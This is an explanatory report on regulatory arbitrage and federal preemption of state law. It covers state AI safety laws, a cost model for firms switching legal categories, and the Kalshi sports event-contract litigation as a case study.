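# Regulatory arbitrage between federal and state authority over AI systems

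## Federal and state power over companies, and what preemption means

Regulatory arbitrage means changing a company's legal category, regulator or location to reduce its regulatory duties while the underlying activity stays much the same. In the United States, the division of power between the federal government and the states often makes this possible. A company is subject to both, and they can impose different duties on the same conduct. When state law conflicts with valid federal law, the federal law prevails, which lawyers call preemption. A company that brings itself under the right federal rule can therefore sometimes avoid the rules of many states at once. The same possibility now arises for artificial intelligence, where states have written most of the law so far.

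### What counts as regulatory arbitrage

*Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) describes two forms of regulatory arbitrage. Jurisdictional arbitrage uses differences between the laws of different places. Before the European Union's new privacy regulation took effect in 2018, Facebook rewrote its terms to move responsibility for 1.5 billion users' data from its Irish office to its American headquarters, where privacy law was looser. Categorical arbitrage uses differences between legal categories, often within one place. Pandora, an internet radio company, bought a broadcast radio station to count as a mixed business and pay lower music royalties, and this purchase, like Facebook's change, made little difference to users.

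Ordinary arbitrage in financial markets tends to eliminate the price differences it exploits, because people buy where a thing is cheap and sell where it is expensive until the prices meet. Regulatory arbitrage leaves the differences it exploits in place. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) illustrates this with a bank that wants exposure to a $100 share. If the bank holds the share, capital rules add a cost of 1%, for a total of $101. If it holds a derivative (a contract that tracks the share's value) under a rule half as costly, the total is $100.50. Trading will not close the 50-cent gap, because it comes from the rules, which only a political process can change.

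Regulatory arbitrage differs from both breaking the law and ordinary compliance planning. If a hypothetical bar sells alcohol without the required license, it breaks the law. If it gets the license and looks for the cheapest course that will qualify its staff, it is doing ordinary compliance planning, because the rule still applies and the bar meets it. If it turns itself into a members' club because clubs need no license, but keeps serving the same people the same drinks, it is engaging in regulatory arbitrage.

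The tax scholar Victor Fleischer called regulatory arbitrage a "perfectly legal planning technique", but Partnoy disputes that label. The people who set up these arrangements differ in how far they believe the law entitles them to lighter treatment, and an arrangement can succeed simply because regulators never detect or challenge it. A court might also decide that the members' club was a bar all along. The word "avoision" describes conduct that could turn out to be either lawful avoidance or illegal evasion. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, finds "scant agreement" on the scope of regulatory arbitrage and warns against stretching the term to all legal avoidance. Lobbying is a separate activity, which Pollman and a co-author call "regulatory entrepreneurship" when changing the law is a significant part of a company's business plan. A company can choose the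 lightest category available today while lobbying for a lighter one.

### The Supremacy Clause and three kinds of preemption

States have a general power, which courts call the police power, to govern for the health, safety and welfare of their people. The federal government has no such power and needs a basis in the Constitution for each law. By default, a company must obey both federal and state law. The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, settles conflicts between the two by making federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binding state judges to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, categorizes the ways federal law displaces, or preempts, state law. In all of them, courts look for what Congress intended.

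Express preemption occurs when the text of a federal statute explicitly overrides state law. If Congress passed an elevator-safety act with the sentence "no state may set its own standard for elevator brakes", a state's brake standard would become unenforceable.

Field preemption happens when federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that a court infers that Congress left states no room to regulate. It bars even state laws that match federal ones. If Congress created a license for private space stations that covered design, crew, maintenance and rescue, for example, a court could strike down a state inspection law that copied the federal checklist word for word. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law that made it a state crime to violate a federal rule on carrying immigration papers, because federal law occupied the field of registering foreign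 nationals. Courts are reluctant to infer field preemption, and a long, detailed federal statute is not enough by itself. Federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, but in 1983 the Court let California delay new nuclear plants until there was somewhere to put the waste, because the state's concern was the economics of electricity.

Conflict preemption happens when the two laws cannot operate together. For example, a company could not obey both a federal rule requiring red warning lamps on delivery robots and a state rule requiring the lamps to be amber. Even when a company can obey both laws, state law gives way if it obstructs what Congress was trying to do. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court blocked a state lawsuit over a car that lacked a driver's airbag. Honda could have installed the airbag without breaking any federal rule. But federal regulators had deliberately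 given carmakers a choice of restraints, partly to bring down costs and win public acceptance, and a verdict for the plaintiff would have removed that choice.

Whether state law applies to a company can depend on the company's legal category. In several cases, patients sued drugmakers under state law for inadequate warnings. In 2009, the Supreme Court let such a suit proceed against the maker of a brand-name drug, because federal law allowed that company to strengthen its label on its own. In 2011 and 2013, the Court blocked similar suits against makers of generic drugs, even though generics are equivalent to the brand-name originals. A generic drug must carry the same label as the original, so its maker could not obey both federal and state law.

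### The presumption against preemption

Many statutes don't make clear how much state law Congress meant to displace. Courts therefore start by assuming that federal law does not override the states' traditional police powers "unless that was the clear and manifest purpose of Congress", in the words of a 1947 decision on grain warehouses. If a preemption clause has two plausible readings, a court that applies this presumption chooses the one that preserves state law. Courts justify this presumption as respect for the states as governments in their own right.

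The Supreme Court applies the presumption against preemption unevenly. The Congressional Research Service lists seven decisions between 2000 and 2013 that found preemption without relying on the presumption. In 2000 the Court refused to apply it to oil-tanker rules, a subject with a long history of federal regulation. In 2009 it applied the presumption to drug labels, although the federal government had regulated those for more than a century. In 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause. By 2023 four federal appeals courts had followed that suggestion, while a fifth, which covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey, kept the presumption for subjects that states have historically regulated. Federal courts in Philadelphia and San Francisco could therefore read the same clause differently.

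Judges disagree about preemption partly because they use different methods. A judge who asks what Congress was trying to achieve will find more obstacles to federal purposes than one who asks only what Congress enacted. Justice Clarence Thomas, a conservative, rejects obstacle preemption altogether. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Assigns Himself A Majority Opinion* (2026) points out that conservatives do not reliably favor broad preemption, since it intrudes on the states.

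In April 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* that there is no preemption "in vacuo", without a constitutional provision or a federal statute behind it. A soldier injured by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan had sued a military contractor under South Carolina law for failing to supervise the bomber, who worked there. Justice Thomas's majority opinion rejected a lower court's view that federal law barred nearly all such suits in wartime. Legal Planet's *An Encouraging Signal About Federal Preemption* (2026) took the ruling as a sign of respect for state authority more generally. That reading needs qualifying, because two months later the Court ruled 7–2 for preemption in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, a case about pesticide labels, with four justices, including Thomas, in both majorities. The difference is that the pesticide statute has an express preemption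 clause, while the contractor in *Hencely* had no such clause to cite. A company arguing for preemption before this Court will probably need to cite statutory or constitutional text.

### One state rule under four federal laws

Suppose a state requires AI developers to report serious accidents to a state office within 15 days. Whether that rule stays in force depends on what kind of federal law Congress passes.

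| Invented federal law | The state's 15-day rule | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Floor: report to a federal office within 30 days; states may be stricter | Stays in force | A state report within 15 days and a federal one within 30 |
| Ceiling: report to a federal office within 30 days; no state may add to this or differ from it | Falls | A federal report within 30 days |
| The same ceiling, with a savings clause for "state laws on public safety" | Stays in force if a court agrees that it is a public-safety law | Either both reports or only the federal one, depending on the court |
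| Moratorium: no state may enforce a law regulating AI for ten years; no federal reporting duty | Stays on the books, unenforceable for ten years | Nothing, unless some other law requires a report |

One statute can contain both a floor and a ceiling. *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) explains that the federal pesticide law lets states regulate pesticides more strictly than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does, but bars them from imposing labeling requirements that differ from the federal ones. *Monsanto* concerned the limit on labeling. A Missouri jury had awarded John Durnell more than $1 million because Roundup, a weedkiller, carried no cancer warning. The EPA had repeatedly concluded that the active ingredient was unlikely to cause cancer and had approved a label without the warning, and Monsanto had to use that label. The Court treated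 the jury's verdict as a state labeling requirement "in addition to or different from" the federal one, so federal law overrode the verdict. A ceiling can therefore block lawsuits by injured people as well as legislation.

A ceiling worded this way still leaves states some authority. The Court has read two statutes of this type to permit state requirements that match the federal ones in substance, and to let a state give injured people damages for violations where federal law offers none. So under the hypothetical ceiling, a state could probably keep its own 30-day reporting rule and attach its own remedy to it.

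Savings clauses do not always protect state law from preemption. Their effect depends greatly on their specific wording, according to a one-page guide to preemption from Duke University (2022). In *Geier*, the auto-safety statute had a clause that preserved liability under state common law (the law that judges make case by case). The clause helped persuade the Court that the statute did not expressly preempt the airbag suit, but the Court still found the suit preempted under the obstacle theory. A state whose 15-day rule falls within a savings clause still has to show that the rule does not interfere with the federal scheme.

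A moratorium is unusual because it can remove a duty without replacing it. In 2025 Congress considered one that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models or systems, whether or not those laws conflicted with any federal rule, but the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1 (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). Hung argues that such a broad ban strained the constitutional limits on preemption. This argument has some force, because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state governments, so a preemption clause has to give private parties a right or place a restriction on them. But the objection is weaker than it seems, because a well-drafted AI moratorium could try to follow the 1978 law that largely deregulated the airlines. That law also told states not to regulate fares, routes or services, and the Supreme Court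 has explained that clause as giving airlines a federal right to conduct their business free of such state rules.

### Who can preempt

Congress can preempt state law by statute, within its constitutional powers. A federal agency can do so only if Congress has given it the authority. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) quotes the Supreme Court's statement that an agency otherwise "literally has no power to act". The EPA's decision on Roundup's label could defeat a Missouri verdict because Congress had told the agency to approve pesticide labels and had barred states from requiring different ones. An agency without such a statute can publish its opinion of a state law, but the law stays in force.

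An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it does not by itself displace state law. A statute that gives the president a power can do so. Congress passed such a statute on Burma sanctions in the 1990s, and the Supreme Court held in 2000 that it preempted a Massachusetts purchasing law aimed at companies doing business in Burma. No comparable statute supports the executive order on state AI laws that President Trump signed in December 2025. The law firm Ropes & Gray concludes that the order has no preemptive force of its own, and *The Coming AI Preemption War*, published by the law firm Manatt, calls it "a statement of intent, not a statute".

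Preemption also has to be established in court. A company can raise it as a defense when a state brings an enforcement action, or sue the responsible state official beforehand, and the federal government can sue the state itself. Ropes & Gray warns that companies must keep obeying the state law until a court rules. A company that stops earlier may owe penalties if the court decides the law is not preempted.

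As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general statute on AI safety. Several states, including California, have passed their own. Bills in Congress would replace some of the duties in those state laws and preserve others.

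## Why firms change their legal category, regulator or location

Courts and regulators can take years to decide whether a company belongs in the legal category it has chosen, and the company does business in the meantime. A firm that switches to a more lightly regulated category therefore saves money immediately but risks losing a larger sum later if a court puts it back in the old category.

### How a firm makes the choice

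Most regulatory duties depend on a definition. Taxi rules apply to taxis, and some state AI safety laws apply only to developers above a stated level of computing power or revenue. A company that wants to avoid a duty looks for a part of the definition it could stop meeting without giving up the business. *A New Paradigm for Financial Regulation* (Friedman and Friesen, 1984) quotes a strategy executive at a large bank who said the bank decided what business it wanted to be in, "and then we get around the laws".

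A company that leaves one legal category usually has to enter another. Uber presents itself as a technology company that connects riders with drivers, and it classifies the drivers as independent contractors, which spares it the costs of having employees. New products sometimes fit several categories at once. Barry and Pollman (2016), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen recounting his lawyer's advice that bitcoin could count as a currency, a commodity and a security, and that the investors' job was to "sneak through the fight" while regulators argued over who was in charge.

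The company then compares costs. The abstract of Victor Fleischer's *Regulatory Arbitrage*, which TaxProf Blog (2010) posted, describes firms that restructure a deal to cut regulatory costs "without unduly altering the underlying economics". "Unduly" allows for some change, and the more lightly regulated category is often a slightly worse way to run the business. Pollman retells Fleischer's example of a company that incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, even though incorporating in Delaware would be the cheapest way to keep its managers in check. The move makes sense as long as the tax saving exceeds the extra cost of doing business that way.

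Many companies act before the legal question is settled. Asking permission may lead to a refusal, and it gives competitors time to organize. Uber reportedly ignored an order from transit regulators to stop operating in San Francisco, its first city, and in Paris it paid its drivers' fines.

Eventually the company has to defend its position in court or get the law changed. Uber did both. It had a plausible argument that its drivers were contractors under existing employment law, but taxi rules in most cities prohibited its business, so it needed new rules. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop, Uber sent its users the contact details of the official responsible. Hundreds of users emailed the official within days, Uber hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. Barry and Pollman point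 out that a credible promise not to enforce a law helps a company as much as amending the law would.

These tactics work less well against federal law. Judges with life tenure have little reason to care how many users a company has. Napster, a music-sharing service, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet, both lost copyright cases in federal court and went bankrupt. One exception is Federal Express, which began lobbying hard for air cargo deregulation in 1976 and got it in 1977. The chairman of its own regulator was an ally, and it succeeded only after its largest competitor switched sides.

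### A simple cost model

A company that stays in the strict category pays for compliance, and it also runs some risk of a penalty, since complicated rules are easy to break by accident. A company that switches pays for lighter compliance and risks a loss if a court or regulator rejects the new category. Call the strict compliance cost S, the chance of a penalty p and the penalty F. Call the lighter compliance cost A, the chance of rejection q and the loss on rejection L. Switching pays when

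A + qL < S + pF, or equivalently when q < (S + pF − A) / L.

In an example with invented numbers, a company spends $10 million complying with strict rules and faces a 5% chance of a $100 million penalty, so staying in its category costs $15 million on average. Complying with the lighter category costs $3 million, but the company loses another $40 million in penalties, refunds and rebuilding if its new classification is rejected. If the chance of rejection, q, is 20%, switching costs $11 million on average and the company should switch. If q is 40%, switching costs $19 million and it should stay. The two options cost the same when q is 30%, so switching can save money on average even if the company's legal theory has a more than one-in-four chance of being rejected.

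Changing the assumptions moves the break-even point a good deal:

| Change to the invented example | Switching pays while q is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 30% |
| Rejection comes three years later, and the firm discounts future money at 10% a year | 40% |
| The firm earns an extra $8 million from new users before the ruling | 50% |
| Penalties build up during the dispute, so rejection costs $60 million | 20% |
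| The firm is small and cannot pay more than $20 million for any penalty or loss | 40% |

Delay usually helps the company, unless penalties grow quickly while it waits. DraftKings and FanDuel, two fantasy-sports companies, had each spent more than $100 million on television advertising by the time New York's attorney general ordered them to stop taking entries in November 2015. They sued and kept signing up users elsewhere. New users bring in revenue and can also make a ban less likely, because officials hesitate to ban something that many voters enjoy. Barry and Pollman call this growing "too big to ban".

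A friendly regulator also lowers q. In the example, a company that puts q at 35% should stay where it is because switching would cost $17 million. If a federal agency endorses the new category and q drops to 15%, switching costs only $9 million. But an agency's endorsement does not bind the courts as a statute does, and the agency's next head may withdraw it. The company may also misjudge how friendly the regulator is. In October 2024, FirstSun and HomeStreet, two banks that planned to merge, announced that federal and Texas banking regulators wanted them to withdraw their applications for approval. Lawyers at Wachtell Lipton discussed the episode in a Columbia Law School blog post on regulatory arbitrage as a risky merger strategy.

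The last row of the table helps explain why so many of these companies are startups. A company cannot lose more than it has, and its officers seldom pay for its losses personally. Yishan Wong, a former head of Reddit, argued that founders who break a minor law risk little more than having the company "sued out of existence". An established company with billions in assets has more to lose by relying on the same legal theory.

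In this model, a tougher penalty can also make leaving more attractive. Suppose a state doubles the $100 million penalty for breaking its strict rule, but a company whose new category fails still loses only $40 million. Staying now costs $20 million, and the break-even point rises from 30% to 42.5%. To avoid this, the state also has to raise the cost of a failed switch, or make failure more likely by defining the category by what a company does instead of what it calls itself.

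Real companies face some limits that the model leaves out. Fleischer lists five: anti-avoidance rules, transaction costs, lawyers' concern for their professional reputations, ethics, and politics. He doubts that ethics and reputation restrain anyone much, given how common the practice is. Pollman adds public approval, which she calls "social license". London refused to renew Uber's license in 2017, partly because Uber had used software called Greyball to show suspected enforcement officials a fake version of its app. Uber got a shorter license than usual the next year, after agreeing to share traffic data and accept an independent board for its British operations. Uber defeated a proposed cap on its cars in New York in 2015, but the city imposed one in 2018 and set a minimum wage that raised drivers' pay by about 23%. Companies can thus lose some of what they gained if the public notices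 and objects, which is unlikely when the arbitrage involves something like a clause in a derivatives contract.

### When a company can escape a rule by moving

Relocating can help a company avoid an origin-based rule, which applies where the company has its charter or offices, or where it builds its product. It doesn't help with a customer-based rule, which applies where the company's customers are. Suppose one state requires safety tests for every AI model trained within its borders, while another requires them for every model offered to its residents. A developer can avoid the first rule by training its models in a rented data center in another state, but it can avoid the second only by giving up its customers in the state that imposes it.

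Companies have repeatedly moved work elsewhere to escape rules that apply where the work is done. When American regulators restricted drone testing, Amazon moved its drone research to Canada and Britain. *The Myth of Competition in the Dual Banking System* (Butler and Macey, 1988) observes that Delaware and South Dakota drew credit-card business away from other states by offering looser rules.

Rules that apply based on where a firm's customers are located are harder to escape by moving. The founders of the music-sharing service Kazaa set it up in the Netherlands and, after litigation there, sold it to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, a Pacific island nation without a copyright law. In 2003 a federal court in Los Angeles ruled that it could hear a copyright suit against the new owner because the company had distributed its software to so many Californians.

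The European Union's privacy regulation covers companies established in the EU and companies elsewhere that offer services to people there. In 2018, Facebook moved data on users outside Europe out of its Irish office. European law had covered those users only because of that office. Facebook could not do the same with its European users, because the regulation would still cover the services it offered them.

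A government can sometimes stop firms from avoiding a rule by changing what makes the rule apply. For its first fifteen years, Amazon avoided collecting most sales tax, which gave it a price advantage of 8% to 10% over local shops, according to Pollman. The Supreme Court had held in 1992 that a state could make a seller collect the tax only if the seller had a physical presence there, so Amazon could avoid collecting it from a state's residents by keeping its warehouses elsewhere. In 2018 the Court dropped that requirement. States could then base the duty on how much a company sold to their residents, and the location of its warehouses mattered much less.

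Companies often stay put even where moving would work, because they cannot choose one of a place's laws without accepting everything else about it. California has high taxes and expensive housing, but it also has engineers, investors and labor law that makes it easy to hire people away from competitors. Amazon invited cities across the country to bid for its second headquarters, then chose two of the most expensive areas, Washington and New York, though it dropped New York after local protests. A company can more easily move a subsidiary, a contract or a single training run than its whole staff.

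When state rules apply based on where a company's customers are, the company gains little by moving to another state. It can stop serving the strict states, as DraftKings and FanDuel did in 2015 when they stayed out of five states whose laws looked unfriendly, but then it loses the revenue from those states. A change of legal category therefore matters a lot in disputes between states and the federal government, because a company that gets into a federal category that preempts state law can keep its customers without following the state rules. Kalshi, an exchange that offers sports wagers as federally regulated contracts, is trying to avoid state gambling law this way.

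### Competition that loosens rules, and markets that tighten them

When companies can leave easily, a regulator that wants to keep them has a reason to be lenient. In 1974 Federal Reserve chairman Arthur Burns told a convention of bankers that the system of bank regulation fostered "competition in laxity". Critics of corporate law make the same complaint about Delaware, which earns much of its revenue from incorporating companies that operate elsewhere.

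Strict rules can spread too, if they come from a large market. In another example with invented numbers, a state with a tenth of a company's customers requires a safer version of its product. Selling the safer version everywhere would cost an extra $5 million a year, while keeping two versions would cost $8 million, so the company will sell the safer version nationwide. If keeping two versions costs only $2 million, it will sell the safer one only where it has to. Political scientists call the spread of strict rules the California effect, after California's car emissions standards, which other states adopted and carmakers designed for.

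Whether AI companies apply a state's rule nationwide probably depends on what the rule requires. An app can detect a user's location and turn off a feature there at little cost, so a state rule about features may stay local. Training a separate model for one state would cost far more, and testing a model for dangerous abilities to satisfy one state also covers that model's use in other states. State rules about training and testing are therefore more likely to become national defaults. They also give companies that dislike them a stronger reason to ask Congress for a federal ceiling on state requirements, since leaving the state would mean giving up a large market.

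The best-known theory of competition between federal and state regulators comes from banking. An American bank can hold a state or a national charter, and since 1950 it has been able to switch without the consent of the regulator it is leaving. In *The Dual Banking System* (1977), Scott compared the regulators to firms that produce different brands of regulation and compete for market share. He expected this competition to push them to let banks into more lines of business. He expected safety standards to change less, because an agency that raised them alone would lose banks to its competitor, while one that lowered them alone would be blamed if banks failed. Scott qualified the comparison with firms, noting that agencies reacted more strongly to losing banks than to the chance of attracting new ones.

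Butler and Macey think competition between federal and state bank regulators is mostly a myth. An ordinary company can choose among fifty-one American jurisdictions for its corporate charter, wherever its offices are, but a bank that dislikes its regulator has only one alternative, and getting a charter there is slow and uncertain. With only two suppliers of bank charters in each state, the regulators can easily cooperate. If a state loosens its rules enough to threaten the federal regulators, Congress can override it with a uniform rule. Henderson and Tung disagree in *Reverse Regulatory Arbitrage*, describing the way banks picked their regulators before the financial crisis as "a race to the bottom". They propose letting bank examiners choose the banks instead.

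Butler and Macey's point about Congress applies beyond banking. States can compete to make AI rules stricter or looser only as long as Congress leaves them room. Countries have no such authority above them. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) argue in *AI regulation* that governments and AI companies will have to trade off the risks of arbitrage and fragmentation. If countries' rules differ, companies can exploit the differences, but they must also satisfy each country's rules separately. They expect some countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, and others with conflicting interests to move toward isolation.

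Congress could remove both problems within the United States with one national rule. But Lancieri and his co-authors warn about capture, in which companies gain control over the rules meant to restrain them, and with a single national rule, companies would have only one rule to influence. This is partly why Scott valued the dual banking system, which he thought prevented banks from forming one cartel protected by one government agency.

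### Who should get to choose

The case for letting companies choose their regulator is that bad rules are hard to remove any other way. A rule that limits competition greatly benefits a few firms, which will fight to keep it, and costs each of millions of customers a little, so they mostly won't fight it. New York took 75 years to increase its taxi licenses from about 12,000 to 13,000, while Uber added almost 12,000 cars in its first four years there. Barry and Pollman see a similar problem in occupational licensing, which covered fewer than 5% of American workers in 1950 and about 30% by the time they wrote. Some states required years of classes before a person could braid hair for money. A company that profits from getting around such a rule has a reason to fight the firms behind it, and may help customers who would never have organized. Defenders of the dual banking system add that a second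 regulator protects banks from arbitrary treatment by the first.

The objection is that the company and the regulator make the choice, while other people may bear the harm. Butler and Macey set out four conditions that economists have identified for competition between governments to produce good laws. Companies must be able to move cheaply, each government must be free to choose its own laws, lawmakers must respond when they lose people or revenue, and all the consequences of a government's laws must fall within its own borders.

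Banking does not meet the last condition. When Butler and Macey wrote, federal deposit insurance charged banks a fixed premium regardless of risk, so a state could let its banks take large risks and leave banks and depositors in other states to cover most of the losses. Murray argues more broadly that the spread of calculated avoidance "systematically undermines our capacities for collective risk management". Competing firms can also suffer. Fleischer argues that arbitrage shifts regulatory costs from well-advised companies to everyone else.

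The taxi and deposit-insurance examples support different conclusions about regulatory arbitrage because the rules protected different people. New York's limit on taxis mainly protected the owners of existing licenses, and riders gained when Uber got around it. Rules on a bank's safety protect people who never dealt with that bank. AI safety rules aimed at catastrophic risks look more like the bank rules. A state that attracts a developer with light rules gets jobs and tax revenue, but if the developer's model helps someone carry out a cyberattack, the victims could be anywhere.

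Butler and Macey proposed two changes to create the real competition they thought banking lacked. They would remove the barriers to opening branches across state lines, and charge each bank an insurance premium that reflected its risk, so that a bank in a lax state would itself pay for the laxity. Such premiums would be difficult to set for catastrophic AI risks, because insurers rely on records of past losses and have almost none for these catastrophes. Liability after the event is also limited because a developer cannot pay out more than it owns, the same limit that makes switching attractive to a startup.

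## Event contracts: sports wagers offered as federal swaps

In January 2025 Kalshi, a New York exchange, began offering contracts on sports results nationwide without state gambling licenses. Kalshi says the contracts are swaps, a class of derivative that Congress placed under the federal derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Most states say the contracts are sports bets. Between April and November 2026, four federal appeals courts ruled on whether states could enforce their gambling laws against Kalshi. One sided with the company and three with the states.

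### How a sports event contract works

An event contract pays out according to whether a specified event happens. Suppose a contract priced at 60 cents pays $1 if the home team wins a football game and nothing if it doesn't. A customer who buys 100 contracts for $60 makes a $40 profit if the home team wins and loses her $60 otherwise. For each contract, someone else has paid 40 cents to take the opposite side, and the winner collects the combined dollar. Ignoring fees, the purchase makes sense if she puts the home team's chances above 60%. If she thinks they are 70%, she expects each contract to pay 70 cents on average, a gain of 10 cents.

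A bookmaker could sell her the same position. At American odds of −150, a $60 bet on the home team wins $40. But the bookmaker sets the odds, takes the other side of the bet and builds its profit into the price. It might charge 62 cents per dollar of payout on the home team and 43 cents on the visitors, so that with balanced bets it collects $1.05 for every dollar it pays out. An exchange instead matches customers with each other and charges them a fee. Its customers can also sell before the game ends. If the home team takes an early lead and the price rises to 80 cents, the buyer can sell her 100 contracts for a $20 profit.

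Kalshi relies on these differences, arguing that it isn't the other party to any trade, doesn't set odds and doesn't profit when customers lose. In August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, dismissed them as "distinctions without differences" in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026), because the legal definition of a swap doesn't depend on any of them. The judges also pointed to an affiliate, Kalshi Trading, that trades on the exchange. They compared a customer at Caesars Sportsbook who bets on the Las Vegas Raiders to win by more than 7.5 points with a Kalshi customer who buys a contract on the same result. Judge Roth, who dissented when the Third Circuit ruled for Kalshi in April in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty* (2026), looked up a single football game on Kalshi's site and found that she could have bet on the winner, the margin, the combined score or whether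 a particular player would score a touchdown.

### What a state gambling license requires

Nearly 40 states had legalized some form of sports betting by July 2025, and a sportsbook needs approval from each state where it takes bets. Many of these states tax the industry to pay for public programs and have detailed rules to protect people from gambling addiction. States also restrict betting by people under 21, Raymond (2026) reported for Reuters in *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*. New Jersey prohibits bets on college sports, and Maryland requires customers to be in Maryland when they bet. Breaking New Jersey's law is a crime punishable by fines of up to $100,000.

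Approval as a federal exchange doesn't impose these duties, and the duties it does impose mostly concern honest trading. For example, AiSeek's *Fourth Circuit backs Maryland's authority to pursue Kalshi over unlicensed sports wagers* (2026), an automated news digest, describes a White House teleprompter operator who traded on what President Trump would say in his speeches. Kalshi banned the operator, who also had to pay the CFTC and give up the winnings. Rules against insider trading protect other traders, but they do little for a 19-year-old who is losing more money than he can afford.

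A sportsbook that follows state law therefore competes with an exchange that sells nearly the same product in more places and with fewer duties. DraftKings and FanDuel, fantasy-sports companies that became large licensed sportsbooks, launched their own prediction-market apps in December 2025. Kalshi's early court victories encouraged Polymarket, another prediction market, to return to the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *ANALYSIS: State Courts Up the Ante on Kalshi's Preemption Gamble* (2025).

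### How Kalshi became a national sports-betting company

Kalshi's claim depends on the Commodity Exchange Act, which grew out of a 1922 law regulating grain futures (agreements to buy or sell grain later at a price fixed now). In 1974 Congress created the CFTC, extended the law far beyond farm products and gave the new agency "exclusive jurisdiction" over trading in certain derivatives. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added swaps to that jurisdiction. Its definition of a swap includes any contract whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

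In 2020, after a nine-month review, the CFTC made Kalshi a designated contract market, the legal term for an exchange that the agency has approved and oversees. Kalshi then offered contracts on subjects such as the economy, the weather and, from 2023, elections.

Adding sports contracts took much less time because a designated exchange doesn't need permission for each new contract. It can "self-certify" by telling the CFTC in writing that the contract complies with the law, and can start trading the next business day. A competitor of Kalshi began offering sports contracts in December 2024, and Kalshi self-certified its own a month later. Kalshi advertised itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 ...". Sports made up over 90% of its trades in 2025 and 95% of its revenue.

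The CFTC could have stopped these contracts under Dodd-Frank, which lets it prohibit event contracts that involve certain activities, including terrorism, war and "gaming", if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The agency's own Rule 40.11 went further and barred exchanges from listing gaming contracts at all. But the CFTC never opened the 90-day review that the rule provides for. When judges at the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Maryland, questioned this hands-off approach, Kalshi's lawyer replied that Congress meant self-certification to be passive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi's Contracts, CFTC Action Draw Scrutiny in Maryland Appeal* (2026).

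Kalshi had earlier taken a different view of sports. In 2024, while fighting the CFTC over its election contracts, it told an appeals court in Washington that elections were not "gaming". It argued that the word referred to games, that a contract on a sports result was the classic example, and that "Congress did not want sports betting to be conducted on derivatives markets". The CFTC dropped its appeal in 2025, after Kalshi had started offering sports contracts.

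State regulators began sending Kalshi cease-and-desist orders in March 2025. Kalshi sued them, arguing that only the CFTC could regulate its contracts. In Nevada, Judge Andrew Gordon first ruled for Kalshi and blocked the state from enforcing its law. Later in 2025, in a case brought by Crypto.com, another exchange, he concluded that sports contracts were not swaps. He then lifted the order protecting Kalshi, which had let the company operate in Nevada for months. Kalshi kept growing during the appeals, and a 2026 funding round valued it at $40 billion.

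### Four appeals courts and two questions

To win, Kalshi must show both that a sports event contract is a swap and that federal law overrides, or preempts, state gambling law when a swap trades on a designated exchange. All four appeals concerned preliminary injunctions, orders that last while a lawsuit continues, so the judges were estimating Kalshi's chances rather than giving final judgment.

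The Third Circuit ruled for Kalshi by two votes to one on April 6. Judge Porter's majority opinion relied on the text of the swap definition, which requires only that an event be "associated with" a financial consequence. The majority reasoned that a game's result can have such consequences for sponsors, advertisers, television networks and local communities. Judge Roth conceded in her dissent that the contracts "fit comfortably" within a plain reading of the definition, but she thought that reading might produce absurd results and declined to decide the point.

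The judges disagreed about which field of law the preemption question concerned. If it was gambling, the case fell in an area that states have regulated for most of American history. Porter defined the field as trading on federally designated exchanges, which Congress had put under the CFTC to spare exchanges a patchwork of state rules. He found both field and conflict preemption, since a state ban would bring the patchwork back, but noted that customers could still bring ordinary state-law claims such as fraud. Roth thought the majority had let Kalshi's registration and branding perform "acts of alchemy". She considered exchange trading too small a part of futures regulation to displace a traditional state power, especially as the Act preserves some state authority.

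The result alone is weak evidence of the majority's confidence in Kalshi's case, because a company seeking a preliminary injunction in the Third Circuit has to show a "reasonable" chance of winning, which can be below 50%. But Porter wrote that the contracts are swaps and that both kinds of preemption apply, which sounds much firmer than the test required.

The Ninth Circuit ruled 3–0 for Nevada on August 28, although it agreed with Kalshi about preemption. Judge Nelson reasoned that "exclusive" jurisdiction excludes everyone else, including states. The same section of the Act preserves state regulators' authority "except as hereinabove provided", which would be pointless if the grant of exclusive jurisdiction took nothing away from the states. The judges also did not apply the presumption against preemption, which would have made Nevada's case easier. Nevada would therefore probably have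 lost if sports contracts were swaps.

Nelson concluded that sports event contracts are not swaps. He conceded that Kalshi's reading had some appeal based on dictionary definitions alone, but he thought it would cover almost anything, since nearly every event has some financial effect on somebody. He therefore required an inherent connection between the event and a financial consequence. He found support for this in the rest of the definition of a swap, which mostly concerns interest rates, currencies, securities and the like.

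The consequences for ordinary sportsbooks also counted against Kalshi. Federal law forbids most people from trading swaps outside a designated exchange. If a bet on the Raiders is a swap on Kalshi, the same bet at Caesars is a swap too, and everyone who places one there breaks federal law. Roth had made a similar point about a bet on a neighborhood ping-pong match. Porter called such examples far-fetched and suggested that federal agencies could exclude them by rule. Nelson answered that Kalshi already offers contracts on table tennis, and that if only an agency's rule keeps such bets out, Congress's definition must have covered them.

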